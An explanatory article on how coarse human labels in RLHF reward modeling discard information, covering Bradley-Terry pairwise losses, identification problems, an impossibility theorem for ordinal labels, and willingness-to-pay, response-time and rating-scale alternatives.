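# Coarse Labels in Reward Modeling and the Information They Discard

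## How a human response becomes a reward

A reward model is a machine-learning model that assigns an output, usually a piece of text, a numerical score meant to predict how much people would approve of it. Developers of AI chatbots train reward models on human judgments and then use the scores to train the chatbot, a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The people who supply the judgments, called raters, fill in a form that captures only part of what they thought about an output. The form may ask which of two answers is better, or for a grade from 1 to 5, or for a word such as "anger", and the entry becomes the label in the training data. A coarse label records different human responses as the same answer. Every label in practical use is coarse to some degree, so the important questions are which differences a format discards, whether anything later depended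 on them, and what keeping them would require.

### One exchange, three labels

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that their chest has felt tight for an hour and their left arm aches, and asks whether it could be stress. Reply A reads: "Call an ambulance now. This may be a heart attack. Do not wait to see if it passes." Reply B reads: "That sounds frightening, and I'm sorry you're going through it. Stress can do strange things to the body. Try some slow breathing and see how you feel in the morning."

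A rater compares the two replies. If she wrote down her whole reaction, she might say that A is right about the one thing that matters and that a user who followed B could die. She might add that B's tone is much better, while A is so curt that a frightened person might close the window instead of following its advice. The best reply would open with A's warning and continue in B's tone, but that reply isn't one of her options. She is sure of her choice but less sure how much a cold tone should count in an emergency. Reading B alarmed her, partly because her father ignored the same symptoms last year.

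| Label | What survives | A different reaction that gives the same label |
|---|---|---|
| "A better than B" | The direction of the choice | "Both are fine, but I like short answers." |
| A: 4, B: 2 | The order, a rough level for each reply, a rough gap | "Neither is dangerous. A is crisp and B is waffle." |
| "Fear" | The kind of feeling | "A's tone scared me." |

The grades carry more information than the choice, but they don't show why each reply lost points. A lost one point for its manner, and B lost three for leaving out the warning. The label "fear" records that the rater was alarmed, which the other two labels omit, but it doesn't show what alarmed her or which reply she would rather the user had received. A developer who counted fear against a reply could end up penalizing the warning. A developer can work out the choice from the grades, since 4 is more than 2, but can't work out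 the grades from the choice, or either one from "fear". None of the three labels records her father's illness, which is an example of hidden context, meaning something that affects a rater's judgment but never reaches the reward model.

### From label to policy

The standard recipe comes from *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the paper on InstructGPT, a set of OpenAI models that preceded ChatGPT. The team hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote good answers to prompts, and fine-tuned GPT-3 on these answers. The contractors then ranked between four and nine model outputs from best to worst for each of some 33,000 prompts. The team used these rankings to train a reward model, a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number.

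In the last step, the team trained the policy, the language model meant to produce high-reward outputs. The policy writes an answer to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable while penalizing the policy for drifting too far from the model the team started with. No rater takes part in this loop, so the policy receives only a number, not what the rater thought of the chest-pain replies.

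The usual link between choices and numbers is the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. It assumes that each reply $y$ to a prompt $x$ has a reward $r(x,y)$, and that the chance of a rater preferring A to B depends only on the difference between their rewards:

$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any difference into a probability. A difference of 0 gives an even chance, a difference of 1 gives 73 percent and a difference of 3 gives 95 percent. To train the reward model, developers adjust it until the choices that raters actually made come out as probable as possible. Writing $y_w$ for the reply that won and $y_l$ for the one that lost, they minimize the average of

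$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

over all the pairs in the dataset. If the model currently scores A at 1.0 and B at 0.2, it gives the rater's choice a probability of 0.69, and the loss on this pair is 0.37. With the two scores swapped the probability falls to 0.31 and the loss rises to 1.17, so training pushes harder on pairs that the model has the wrong way round. The size of the push depends on the current scores and on nothing else. A pair in which B might have killed someone and a pair in which B had a spelling mistake enter the formula identically.

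The same formula applies to rankings. A ranking of four outputs yields six pairs and a ranking of nine yields 36, and Ouyang and colleagues averaged the loss over these pairs. Their raters also gave each output an overall quality grade from 1 to 7 and filled in yes-or-no entries, including "gives harmful advice", which fits reply B fairly well. The reward model's loss has no term for the grade or the yes-or-no entries.

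*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes a popular alternative, known as DPO, that trains the policy directly on the same preference pairs, without a separate reward model. DPO still uses the Bradley–Terry formula, but it computes a reply's reward from how much more probable the reply is under the policy than under the starting model. Because the labels are the same, DPO also lacks any information they leave out.

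### Label schemes as many-to-one maps

A label scheme is the fixed set of answers a rater may give, together with the rule for recording them. Let $H$ be the set of all full reactions a rater could have and $L$ the set of permitted labels. The scheme is then a map $f: H \to L$. It is many-to-one, so some distinct reactions $h_1$ and $h_2$ get the same label, $f(h_1) = f(h_2)$. Anything a developer later computes from the label alone, including a reward model, must treat $h_1$ and $h_2$ alike, because $g(f(h_1)) = g(f(h_2))$ for every function $g$, however large the network that computes it.

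The number of values a label can take limits how much information it can carry. A pairwise choice has two possible values, so it carries at most one bit. Two grades on a five-point scale allow 25 combinations, or about 4.6 bits, and a ranking of nine outputs allows 362,880 orders, or about 18.5 bits. These are upper limits, and the information is useful only if it answers a question somebody needed answered. One bit recording whether a reply omits an urgent warning might be more useful to a developer than a careful ranking of replies by charm.

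A labeling scheme includes both the list of allowed answers and the rule for turning a rater's reaction into one of them. Ouyang and colleagues prioritized helpfulness to the user when they collected training labels, but told raters to prioritize truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations. A rater who had the same reaction to the same two replies could therefore enter different labels at the two stages.

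### Noise and identification

Raters disagree with each other, and with themselves on a different day. InstructGPT's training raters agreed with each other on about 73 percent of comparisons. More data reduces some of the error this causes, but not all of it. Suppose 70 percent of all possible raters would choose A. A sample of 100 raters will typically miss that figure by about five percentage points, and a sample of 10,000 by about half a point. In the Bradley–Terry model, a 70 percent share corresponds to a reward difference of $\log(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$, and the estimate approaches that value as the number of raters grows. *ResponseRank* (2025) restates the classical guarantee that, for a fixed set of items with enough comparisons linking them, the estimated scores converge on the true ones, up to a constant added to all of them.

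Identification is the separate question of whether any amount of data could determine what one wants to estimate. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) calls a preference model identifiable if an infinite, exhaustive set of preferences would be enough to infer a reward function that leads to the same behavior as the true one. When identification fails, at least two different states of the world produce exactly the same data, and collecting more data only makes the developer more certain of an estimate that fits both.

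Two very different populations of raters could produce the 70 percent preference for A. In one, every rater notices that B lacks the warning but thinks the replies are nearly equal, perhaps because they assume anyone with chest pain has already phoned for help. In the other, 40 percent of raters notice the omission, and all of them choose A. The remaining 60 percent miss it, see no difference between the replies and split evenly, which adds 30 points. The reward model learns a difference of 0.85 from either population, but in the second that number badly understates how strongly the raters would have preferred A if they had all read carefully.

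*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) distinguishes comparisons that are "hard because close" from those that are "hard because hidden". It models the log-odds of a choice as $\eta + \beta\Delta$, where $\Delta$ is the difference in reward that a rater would find on full reflection, $\beta$ is the attention the rater brings to that pair, and $\eta$ is a default such as a liking for tidy formatting. With the defaults set to zero, a clear majority identifies the better reply but not how much better it is. For example, a log-odds of 0.85 fits equally well with a small difference given more attention ($\Delta = 0.85$, $\beta = 1$) and a large difference given less ($\Delta = 8.5$, $\beta = 0.1$). Xing proves that if the defaults can take any value, every possible assignment of rewards can be made to fit the observed choice rates. Resolving the ambiguity takes a different kind of evidence,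 such as judgments from a rater with more time or answers to a second question about safety.

Pairwise labels limit what a reward model can learn, even with unlimited data. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, show that such data encode the probability that one reply beats the other for each prompt and pair of replies. If those probabilities fit the Bradley–Terry form, training recovers them. If they do not, training finds the nearest set that does, which can rank replies in the wrong order. Xing constructs a case with three replies worth 2, 1 and 0, in which a majority favors the better reply in every pair. The majority is by far the largest for the middle reply over the worst, because that difference is the easiest to see. As a result, the fitted model ranks the middle reply first.

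Some failures of identification are harmless. Adding 10 points to the reward of every reply to the chest-pain prompt changes no predicted choice, and Rafailov and colleagues prove that it does not change the best policy either. Failing to identify the relative size of improvements on different prompts does matter. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) point out in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that fixing a dangerous medical error on one prompt and polishing the style on another each count as one win in the data, although a model that cannot do both has to trade them off.

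### Where the losses occur

Some of the rater's reaction is lost because the form has no option for it. She wanted reply A's warning in reply B's tone but had no way to say so. If both replies had left out the warning and the form had no "both are bad" option, she would have had to pick one, and the kinder reply would have been recorded as the good one.

A reply that barely earns a 4 gets the same grade as one that nearly earns a 5, while two almost identical replies on either side of the boundary between two grades get different ones. Raters also put these boundaries in different places, so a strict rater's 3 and a lenient rater's 4 may express the same opinion.

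Most datasets then merge the raters' choices. If two nurses choose A and three people without medical training choose B, a majority vote records "B better than A" and discards the fact that both nurses chose A.

The missing reasons may be the most serious gap in the chest-pain case. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) observes that the Bradley–Terry objective models the label without capturing which qualities decided it or how much each one counted, so the reward model has to rely on statistical patterns across similar examples. A gives the warning and B doesn't, but A is also shorter, blunter and less sympathetic. Any of these four differences could equally explain a single "A better than B" label. Other pairs may help separate these explanations if the dataset happens to include blunt replies that lose and warm replies that carry warnings.

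Training the policy can turn gaps in the labels into changes in its behavior. The training algorithm searches for whatever raises the score, so if the reward model has attributed part of A's win to bluntness, the policy will become blunter, including with users who have no chest pain.

### Label formats in 2025 and 2026

Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook that covers practice up to 2026, describes several forms of human feedback. Raters grade single outputs from 1 to 5, or compare two outputs on a five-point scale with a tie in the middle. Anthropic used an eight-point scale without a tie for early versions of its chatbot Claude. Users of finished products click a thumb up or down, and visitors to Arena, a public site for comparing models, vote for one of two answers or declare a tie. NVIDIA's HelpSteer3 is among the recent datasets with graded comparisons.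 *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also lists written critiques and annotations against individual rules. Not all post-training uses such labels. The RLHF Book, the online version of Lambert's textbook, also describes a newer method that takes its reward from automatic checks, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct.

Developers collect more detailed preference data than they train on. Lambert, in *Lecture 8*, reports that almost everyone still reduces comparisons to a winner and a loser for the Bradley–Terry loss and stores the ratings separately. Outsiders can do little to check this, because as of 2026 no open model comes with both fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers gathered them. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, likewise find that datasets increasingly record how much better one reply is, but training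 methods built for two-way choices largely ignore this information.

*Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (Liu, Pan and colleagues, 2024) reports that raters for Meta's Llama 3 marked the winning reply as "significantly better", "better", "slightly better" or "marginally better", and that the developers then merged the top two levels and discarded the rest. A rating of "significantly better" would therefore have counted the same as "better", and a rating of "slightly better" would not have counted at all.

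## Pairwise choices and the missing strength of preference

A pairwise choice records which of two replies a rater prefers and not by how much. That is enough to pick the better reply, but a developer also needs the strength of the preference when one improvement makes something else worse. Training a language model involves many such trade-offs, because changing the network to improve one answer also changes others. Strength of preference also matters when an action's outcome is uncertain. *ResponseRank* describes an AI system choosing between a safe, mediocre action and a risky one that is usually good but occasionally catastrophic. Ranking the three outcomes doesn't settle which action to take, because that depends on how much worse the catastrophe is.

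### Reading size from choice frequencies

The Bradley–Terry model gets a size out of choices by using how often raters agree. Solving its formula for the difference in reward gives

$$r(x,A) - r(x,B) = \log\frac{p}{1-p},$$

where $p$ is the share of raters who choose A. If 75 percent choose A, the gap is 1.10, and if 99 percent do, it is 4.60. The idea is that raters make random errors of judgment, which will often hide a small difference in quality but rarely a large one.

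Whitfill and Slocum object that nearly everyone also notices some trivial differences. Suppose two replies differ only in that one contains an obvious spelling error. In another pair, one reply gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerous advice. If 99 percent of raters choose the better reply in each pair, the Bradley–Terry model gives both pairs a reward gap of 4.60. A policy trained on these rewards gains as much from correcting the spelling error as from replacing dangerous advice with accurate information.

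The trouble arises because the Bradley-Terry model, according to *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024), requires the errors in raters' comparisons to follow one logistic distribution, with the same spread for every prompt and pair. A wider spread hides the size of a gap, as low attention does in Xing's model, so a true gap of 46 with errors ten times as wide would also produce 99 percent agreement.

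Two papers give good reasons to expect the spread to vary. *Multinomial logit processes and preference discovery* (2020) distinguishes how intensely someone prefers one option from how easy the two options are to compare, and defines a "psychometric utility" as a scale whose differences represent both. The Bradley–Terry model assumes that such a scale exists. *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026), an economics paper on random choice, discusses models in which the difficulty of a comparison enters separately from the difference in value. In these models, people choose more randomly when they must trade off unlike attributes.

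Raters must make this kind of trade-off between the two replies about chest pain, since A has the warning and B has the kinder tone. The spelling pair involves no such trade-off, so raters might split 90 to 10 over the chest pain and 99 to 1 over the spelling. The medical correction would then get a gap of 2.20, less than half that of the spelling correction.

Large gaps are also hard to measure from frequencies, even if the spread is constant. If 99.9 percent of raters would choose A, a sample of 100 raters will be unanimous about nine times in ten, and the estimated gap is infinite when the sample is unanimous. Whitfill and Slocum point out that datasets typically contain only one comparison of any two replies, so the observed share is either 0 or 100 percent.

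With one label on a pair, the Bradley–Terry loss keeps falling as the reward gap grows, from 0.31 at a gap of 1 to 0.007 at 5 and 0.00005 at 10, and never reaches a minimum. The reward model still ends up with finite gaps because the same network scores every pair. If replies with an urgent warning win most comparisons but lose a few, the network can't score all of them far above the alternatives. In effect, it estimates how often such replies win across pairs that it treats as similar.

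This pooling does recover some information about strength. *ResponseRank* trained Bradley–Terry models on synthetic data, where the true utilities were known, and found a clearly positive correlation between the true and learned utility gaps. A model that also received simulated response times did better. But the simulated choices followed one rule for every pair in a dataset, so the test did not account for the possibility that some comparisons, such as medical ones, may be noisier than others, such as spelling.

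Pukdee and colleagues derive the Bradley–Terry score in one simple case. If the winning and losing replies to a prompt come independently from two distributions, $p_+$ and $p_-$, a reply's score is $\log\big(p_+(y \mid x)/p_-(y \mid x)\big)$. A reply that is 99 times as common among the winners as among the losers scores 4.60. The formula doesn't include how much anyone gained from those wins.

### The impossibility theorem

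Whitfill and Slocum prove that the problem goes beyond the Bradley–Terry model. They consider algorithms that receive a list of prompts, each with two replies and a label for the better one, and then choose a language model from a set of feasible ones. No such algorithm can choose the most preferred model for every feasible set and every possible preference, no matter how long the list is.

The proof needs only two models and two prompts. Suppose the first prompt is about chest pain and the second asks for a cover letter. Model 1 gives the urgent warning but makes a spelling error in the letter. Model 2 omits the warning and writes a flawless letter. Now consider two developers, who value the corrections as follows:

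| | Adding the warning | Fixing the spelling | Preferred model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer P | 100 | 0.2 | Model 1 |
| Developer Q | 0.2 | 100 | Model 2 |

Developer Q's priorities are odd, but they might make sense for someone selling a proofreading tool. Both developers prefer the reply with the warning to the one without, and the flawless letter to the misspelled one, so they would supply identical labels. An algorithm that gets identical data returns the same model, which won't match the priorities of one of the two developers. More labels of the same kind can't help, because P and Q would agree on those as well.

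Whitfill and Slocum assume that preferences over models are complete, transitive, continuous and independent. Complete means that the developer can compare any two models, and transitive means that the rankings never form a loop. Continuity rules out an outcome so bad that no chance of it, however small, is acceptable. Independence means that mixing the same third model into both options doesn't reverse a preference. Together these conditions imply that the value of a model $\pi$ is a sum over prompts and replies,

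$$U(\pi) = \sum_{x}\sum_{y} \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x,y).$$

The impossibility result doesn't depend much on these conditions. They narrow the range of preferences an algorithm has to handle, and the algorithm still fails.

The limit on feasible models is more important. If some feasible model gave the best available reply to every prompt, one could find it from wins and losses alone, without knowing whether the warning matters more than the spelling. Real training has limits, such as the penalty for drifting and the fixed size of the network. Whitfill and Slocum looked for signs of trade-offs by tracking the loss on 100 validation examples during a DPO run. The average loss fell, but the loss on 27 percent of the examples rose. This fits their account, although some of those increases may have come from ordinary overfitting rather than trade-offs.

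The theorem is also a worst-case result. It shows that an algorithm restricted to such labels must sometimes choose the wrong model, but not how often. If the model that wins on more prompts usually also wins on the important ones, counting wins will usually give the right answer.

Here, "ordinal" means only that the labels compare two replies to the same prompt. The question "Would you rather have the warning added or the spelling fixed?" is also a two-way choice, but P and Q would answer it differently. *ResponseRank* notes that, under reasonable assumptions, ranking comparisons by strength is enough to determine a utility function up to its zero point and unit. The obstacle is therefore that raters never compare improvements across prompts. A developer could ask them to do so without asking anyone for a number.

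### Whether noise weakens the theorem

The theorem's most debatable assumption is that the labels contain no errors, since real raters do make errors. If the Bradley–Terry model held exactly and every pair had enough labels, P's raters would choose the warning more consistently than Q's raters. The two datasets would then differ, and the proof would no longer hold, because the rate of disagreement among labels would reveal the strength of preference that individual labels omit.

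The proof holds again, however, if the spread of the errors can differ between prompts. Let P value the warning at 5 and the spelling at 1, with errors five times as wide on the medical prompt. Let Q value the warning at 1 and the spelling at 5, with errors five times as wide on the spelling prompt. The gap divided by the spread is then 1 on both prompts for both developers, so 73 percent of raters choose the better reply in every case. P and Q therefore remain indistinguishable even with an unlimited number of labels on each pair.

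Noise therefore helps only a developer who knows how its spread varies from prompt to prompt, and pairwise choices don't supply that knowledge. Whitfill and Slocum prove that multiplying the rewards on one prompt by 10 and leaving the others alone can change which model is best under their sum. A developer needs a common unit across prompts to make trade-offs, and the Bradley–Terry model obtains one by assuming that raters are equally noisy about everything.

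### Putting a price on an improvement

Whitfill and Slocum propose money as the common unit. Their raters first chose the better reply and then entered the most they would pay to get it instead of the worse one, an amount economists call willingness to pay. An improvement worth \$5 is worth as much as five improvements worth \$1 each, provided that a dollar has the same value to the rater throughout. On a five-point scale, nobody has established that the step from 1 to 2 is worth as much as the step from 4 to 5.

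To train on these amounts, Whitfill and Slocum replace the Bradley–Terry loss with a squared error,

$$\big(r(x,y') - r(x,y) - w\big)^2,$$

where $w$ is the amount the rater would pay to move from reply $y$ to reply $y'$. If the reward model currently has a gap of 1 for two pairs, and the rater priced them at \$5 and 20 cents, training widens the first gap and narrows the second. The Bradley–Terry loss would widen both. Whitfill and Slocum prove that with truthful amounts for every pair of replies, this method always finds the most preferred feasible model. They also derive a version of DPO that uses the squared error, called CDPO.

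Five raters, some undergraduates and others freelancers with labeling experience, supplied over 25,000 judgments. The prompts and replies came from Arena and a public Anthropic dataset, and the resulting collection, CardinalPrefs, is also public. By the raters' own estimate, adding an amount made each label take roughly 6 to 10 percent longer, a small increase that is worthwhile if the amounts are any good. Some labels aren't in dollars, because Whitfill and Slocum also tried setting a reference improvement to 1 and asking for other values relative to it.

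The two printed examples look sensible. For a question about common data structures, the better reply listed several and the worse one was just the spreadsheet error "#NAME?". The rater scored the difference at 6.34. For a question about the phrase "nuclear family", both replies were adequate and the difference was 0.13.

Whitfill and Slocum also observe that the amounts cluster more tightly around the center than a logistic distribution would, and count this as evidence against the Bradley–Terry model. This check is less convincing, because the model assumes a logistic distribution only for the errors on a given pair. It doesn't restrict how the true gaps vary from one pair to another, so a histogram of amounts across thousands of different pairs can't refute it.

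The other check compared a model trained with CDPO on the amounts to one trained with DPO on the choices, measuring how well each predicted the amounts on held-out pairs. The CDPO model's mean squared error was 55.92 percent lower. CDPO trains a model to minimize this same error on the same kind of label, while DPO doesn't use the amounts, so CDPO was almost certain to do better if the amounts followed any pattern. The result rules out that raters typed random numbers, but it can't show that the amounts measure importance, because a rater who always paid more for longer replies would be just as predictable. A fairer test would have both models predict something neither had trained on, such as which of two corrections a new set of raters would prefer.

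### Three experiments

The first experiment comes closest to testing the theorem. Whitfill and Slocum used pairs of models that differed on only three prompts, few enough for a rater to judge each model as a whole. The rater compared the replies, gave an amount for each prompt, and then said which model was better overall. DPO and CDPO each mixed the two models using a single weight $\theta$, and a method succeeded if it put more weight on a model the rater liked at least as much as the other.

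If each model has one fixed reply per prompt, the single weight $\theta$ implies the same reward gap, $\beta \log\big(\theta/(1-\theta)\big)$, on all three prompts, where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for drifting. DPO puts more weight on the model that wins on more prompts. CDPO sets the gap to the average of the three amounts, so it favors the model with the larger total. If Model 2 is better on two prompts by 20 cents each and Model 1 is better on the third by \$100, DPO favors Model 2 and CDPO favors Model 1.

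CDPO, which uses the total amount, succeeded in 90.3 percent of 401 cases, and DPO, which counts wins, succeeded in 83.3 percent. The methods disagreed in 48 cases, where CDPO succeeded 91.7 percent of the time and DPO 33.3 percent. These percentages add up to more than 100 because both methods were correct when a rater was indifferent between the models. They work out to 12 cases of indifference, 32 in which only CDPO was right and 4 in which only DPO was.

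The result depends on the rater judging their own priorities well. The same person supplied the dollar amounts and the overall verdict, so someone who has just written \$100 next to one correction may favor the model that makes it simply to be consistent. Whitfill and Slocum also report that they piloted several versions of the cross-labeling setup and expanded this one after seeing promising results. Choosing a version this way tends to inflate the measured effect.

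The second experiment used a reward model instead of human raters. For each pair of replies in UltraFeedback, a large public preference dataset, CDPO received the exact difference between the two rewards, while DPO received only which reply scored higher. Both methods trained Mistral-7B, an open language model with seven billion parameters. CDPO's gain in reward over the starting model was about 50 percent larger than DPO's, as measured by the same reward model. CDPO gained more in 2,000 training steps than DPO did in 14,000, and its advantage was greatest on pairs with large reward differences. Because CDPO was trained on exact differences from the reward model that scored it, the result is best read as an estimate of how much perfect strength labels would help, and labels from humans would presumably help less.

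The third experiment used the same training procedure with the CardinalPrefs labels. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rated how important each improvement was and judged whether it concerned substance or style. The Arena-Hard benchmark compares a model's answers with GPT-4's.

| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred reply, all held-out pairs | 51.1% | 51.6% |
| Weighted by willingness to pay | 52.8% | 56.7% |
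| Weighted by importance, as rated by Claude | 46.0% | 49.0% |
| Improvements of substance | 44.8% | 47.2% |
| Improvements of style | 66.7% | 55.6% |
| Wins on Arena-Hard | 3.8% | 5.9% |

As the theory predicts, raw accuracy is nearly equal, and CDPO does better on important pairs and worse on style. A developer who accepts the amounts raters were willing to pay should welcome this trade-off. CDPO trained on such amounts, which weakens both the error comparison and the gain on pairs weighted by willingness to pay, so the importance ratings and Arena-Hard are better evidence.

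The scores themselves are much less encouraging than the differences between them. Both methods do barely better than chance overall, and on improvements in substance both favor the worse reply more often than the better one. Whitfill and Slocum correctly report almost 55 percent more wins on Arena-Hard, but this is about two extra wins per hundred. The table has no error bars. Its two style figures equal six ninths and five ninths, so they may come from very few examples.

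The results look unstable when the run is repeated with different values of $\beta$. At $\beta = 0.01$, CDPO's raw accuracy rises to 65.0 percent, against 50.0 percent for DPO. At 0.25, both fall to 34.0 percent, far below chance. CDPO matches or beats DPO on every measure that Whitfill and Slocum repeated, which is some evidence that its advantage is real, but the size of that advantage is very uncertain. On tests of knowledge and reasoning, the methods scored within half a percentage point of each other.

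### What a stated price measures

None of the raters paid anything. Whitfill and Slocum defend this by citing *A Meta-Analysis of Hypothetical Bias in Stated Preference Valuation*, by Murphy, Allen and colleagues, as evidence that stated and real payments don't differ greatly. The review covers 28 studies that measured both. The median ratio of stated to actual amounts was 1.35, but some very large overstatements raised the mean to 2.60.

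If every rater doubled every amount, all the rewards would double and the best model would stay the same. But Murphy and colleagues found that people overstate larger amounts by a larger factor. In their simplest model, people who state \$7.18 would actually pay \$3.89, and people who state \$26.55 would pay \$10.24. If these were the amounts for two improvements, the second would look 3.7 times as valuable as the first but be worth only 2.6 times as much. Dividing each rater's amounts by a constant can't correct this, so training on stated amounts would put too much weight on the largest improvements.

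Schmidt and Bijmolt (2020), in *Accurately measuring willingness to pay for consumer goods*, analyzed 77 studies and found a smaller average overstatement of 21 percent, again larger for more valuable products. They also found that asking people directly for an amount was more accurate than inferring it from choices among products with different prices, which supports the format Whitfill and Slocum chose. Both reviews concern goods people could buy. A better paragraph from a chatbot has no familiar price, so the bias could be larger or smaller there.

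Dollar amounts also depend on a rater's income. A rater with a high income may offer \$20 for an improvement when a student who cares about it equally would offer \$2. Whitfill and Slocum divide each rater's amounts by that rater's standard deviation, which removes any constant proportional difference between raters. This correction assumes that the raters' true preferences vary equally in strength. If one rater receives only medical prompts and another only spelling corrections, the division gives both sets of amounts the same spread and removes the greater importance of the medical prompts. Giving each rater a random mix of prompts would largely avoid this problem, but the division would still remove the difference when one rater cares more about everything.

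With five raters, one person's habits can affect a fifth of the data. Only one rater gave an amount for each training example, so the training labels can't show how much two people would differ over the price of the same correction. On a small separate set, the raters agreed about 67 percent of the time. Whitfill and Slocum treat the preferences they want to learn as those of a single developer, which sets aside how to combine judgments from raters who disagree.

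Raters can also price only the differences they notice. Someone who doesn't know that chest tightness and an aching arm can signal a heart attack might offer 50 cents for reply A because it is shorter. In *Two Cheers for Willingness to Pay*, Sunstein (2026) defends the measure on grounds of autonomy and welfare but concedes that missing information and behavioral biases can distort it. This limitation is serious for safety-critical errors, because the raters most likely to underprice the correction are those who would have followed the bad advice.

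*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some of raters' answers reflect stable preferences, some reflect weak preferences that the task helps to shape, and some reflect no preference. This applies to choices as well as amounts. A rater with no real opinion who must choose produces one arbitrary bit, but if they must also name a price, they could produce an arbitrary \$40, and the squared error would give that label a great deal of influence.

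### Strength without a price

Several groups have tried to infer strength of preference from data that raters produce anyway. The most developed proposal uses response times, on the theory that people decide faster when they have a stronger preference. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Echenique, Fallah and colleagues, 2026) uses the drift-diffusion model from psychology. The model treats a decision as a running total of noisy evidence, which drifts toward the better option at a speed $v$ equal to the difference in utility. The person decides when the total reaches a boundary, $b$ for one option or $-b$ for the other. The chance of choosing the better option is $\sigma(2bv)$, which is the Bradley–Terry formula, and the average decision time is $b\tanh(bv)/v$.

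Decision times still indicate the strength of a preference when raters almost always make the same choice. With $b = 1$, raters choose the better option 99.8 percent of the time at a gap of 3 and more than 99.999 percent of the time at a gap of 6. No realistic number of raters could separate these two frequencies, but the average decision time falls by half, from 0.33 to 0.17 units. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (2025) uses a closely related model, which also reduces to Bradley–Terry when the times are ignored.

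Echenique and colleagues prove that choices and response times together identify the average utility difference in a population with varied preferences, even if each anonymous rater makes only one choice. Choices alone don't identify this average. The method requires all raters to be equally cautious, which means they share the same decision boundary. In tests on simulated data and on people's choices between earlier and later payments, it avoided the persistent error of a method that used only choices. Standard preference datasets for language models don't yet record response times.

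It is unclear whether response times would solve the original problem. A rater can spot a misspelled word in a second but might need several minutes to check a medical claim. Under the drift-diffusion model, the quick decision would indicate a strong preference and the slow one a weak preference, so adding response times could make the spelling correction look even more valuable than the medical one.

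*ResponseRank* ranks comparisons by a signal of preference strength, where possible only against others by the same rater, and trains the reward model to give stronger preferences larger reward gaps. The paper tests this method on real data from MultiPref, which has 227 raters and four judgments per comparison, and scores the trained models on RewardBench 2, a test of whether reward models recognize better replies. Response times performed poorly as a signal, perhaps because they included time the raters spent filling in other entries. Using the raters' own labels of "slight" or "clear" preference raised the score by 0.6 percentage points over Bradley–Terry, but the gain was not statistically significant. Afsharrad and colleagues instead learn from the data how far apart such grades lie.

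Agreement among the four raters worked best, adding 3.0 points. But agreement is a choice frequency, so it has the same flaw as the Bradley–Terry estimate: an obvious spelling correction would score as highly as a medical one. A higher score on RewardBench 2 also shows that the reward model orders replies better, not that it has learned how much each improvement is worth.

Whitfill and Slocum suggest lotteries as another way to measure the strength of preferences. A rater could choose between a guaranteed spelling correction and some chance of the medical correction. If the rater is indifferent when that chance is one in 500, the medical correction is worth 500 times as much, and this method doesn't require putting a price on either correction. People are bad at reasoning about chances that small, so asking them directly which correction they would rather have may be more reliable, although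 each answer would show only which of the two gaps is larger.

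## Rating scales and the spacing between grades

Raters who can't put a price on an improvement can usually still grade it, and developers already collect two kinds of grades. A rater may score one output on its own, for example from 1 to 5, or compare two outputs and mark one as "slightly better" or "significantly better". Both methods produce ordinal labels, which have an order but no known distances between them. On an interval scale, by contrast, all steps are equal. A developer who averages or subtracts grades treats them as cardinal labels, whose differences can be compared.

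A strict rater who marks every output down by a point distorts single scores but not graded comparisons, because the point comes off both outputs. But a graded comparison doesn't record whether both outputs were good or both were terrible.

Researchers studying generated text often have raters score each text on its own. *Repairing the Cracked Foundation* (2022), a survey of evaluation methods, cites a count in which 82 of 147 rating studies used Likert scales, the ordered answer scales used in questionnaires. The survey also reports some objections to this method: raters find the scales unintuitive and agree poorly with one another, and most of the usual statistics don't suit ordinal data.

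### The threshold model

The usual statistical account treats a grade as a rounded reading of a hidden continuous scale. The rater's impression of an output falls somewhere on that scale, and thresholds mark the points at which the rater moves from one grade to the next. Suppose the scale runs from 0 to 10 and two raters have these thresholds:

| Rater | Between 1 and 2 | Between 2 and 3 | Between 3 and 4 | Between 4 and 5 |
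|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 2 | 4 | 6.5 | 9 |
| Lenient | 1 | 2.5 | 4.5 | 7 |

Even when both raters think a reply is worth 6, the strict one gives it a 3 and the lenient one gives it a 4. Their grades can also put two replies in the wrong order. If the strict rater grades a reply worth 6.4 and the lenient rater grades one worth 4.6, the worse reply gets the higher grade.

A rater's impression of the same reply also varies from one occasion to another, so the model gives each grade a probability. If $s$ is the reply's hidden value and $\zeta_k$ is the threshold between grades $k$ and $k+1$, then

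$$P(\text{grade} \le k) = \sigma(\zeta_k - s),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function of the Bradley–Terry model. A reply whose value lies 1 above the threshold between 3 and 4 has a 27 percent chance of getting a 3 or less. Statisticians call this version the ordered logit model. The ordered probit model uses a normal distribution instead of a logistic one.

The top and bottom grades have a threshold on only one side, so each covers an unlimited range. *Survey of the State of the Art in Natural Language Generation* (2017) gives the example of a rater who gives a clumsy weather report the lowest grade and then has no way to record that the next one is even worse. A slider might allow finer judgments, but if its ends are fixed, it has the same problem there. For a reward model, the bottom of the scale matters most, because a reply that might kill someone can get the same 1 as a reply that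 is merely useless.

### How spacing changes an average

Suppose two raters grade reply C and both give it a 3. They also grade reply D, and one gives it a 1 and the other a 4. Which reply has the higher average depends on what the grades are worth:

| Worth of grades 1 to 5 | Average for C (3, 3) | Average for D (1, 4) |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 3 | 2.5 |
| 0, 2, 4, 8, 11 | 4 | 4 |
| 0, 1, 2, 10, 11 | 2 | 5 |

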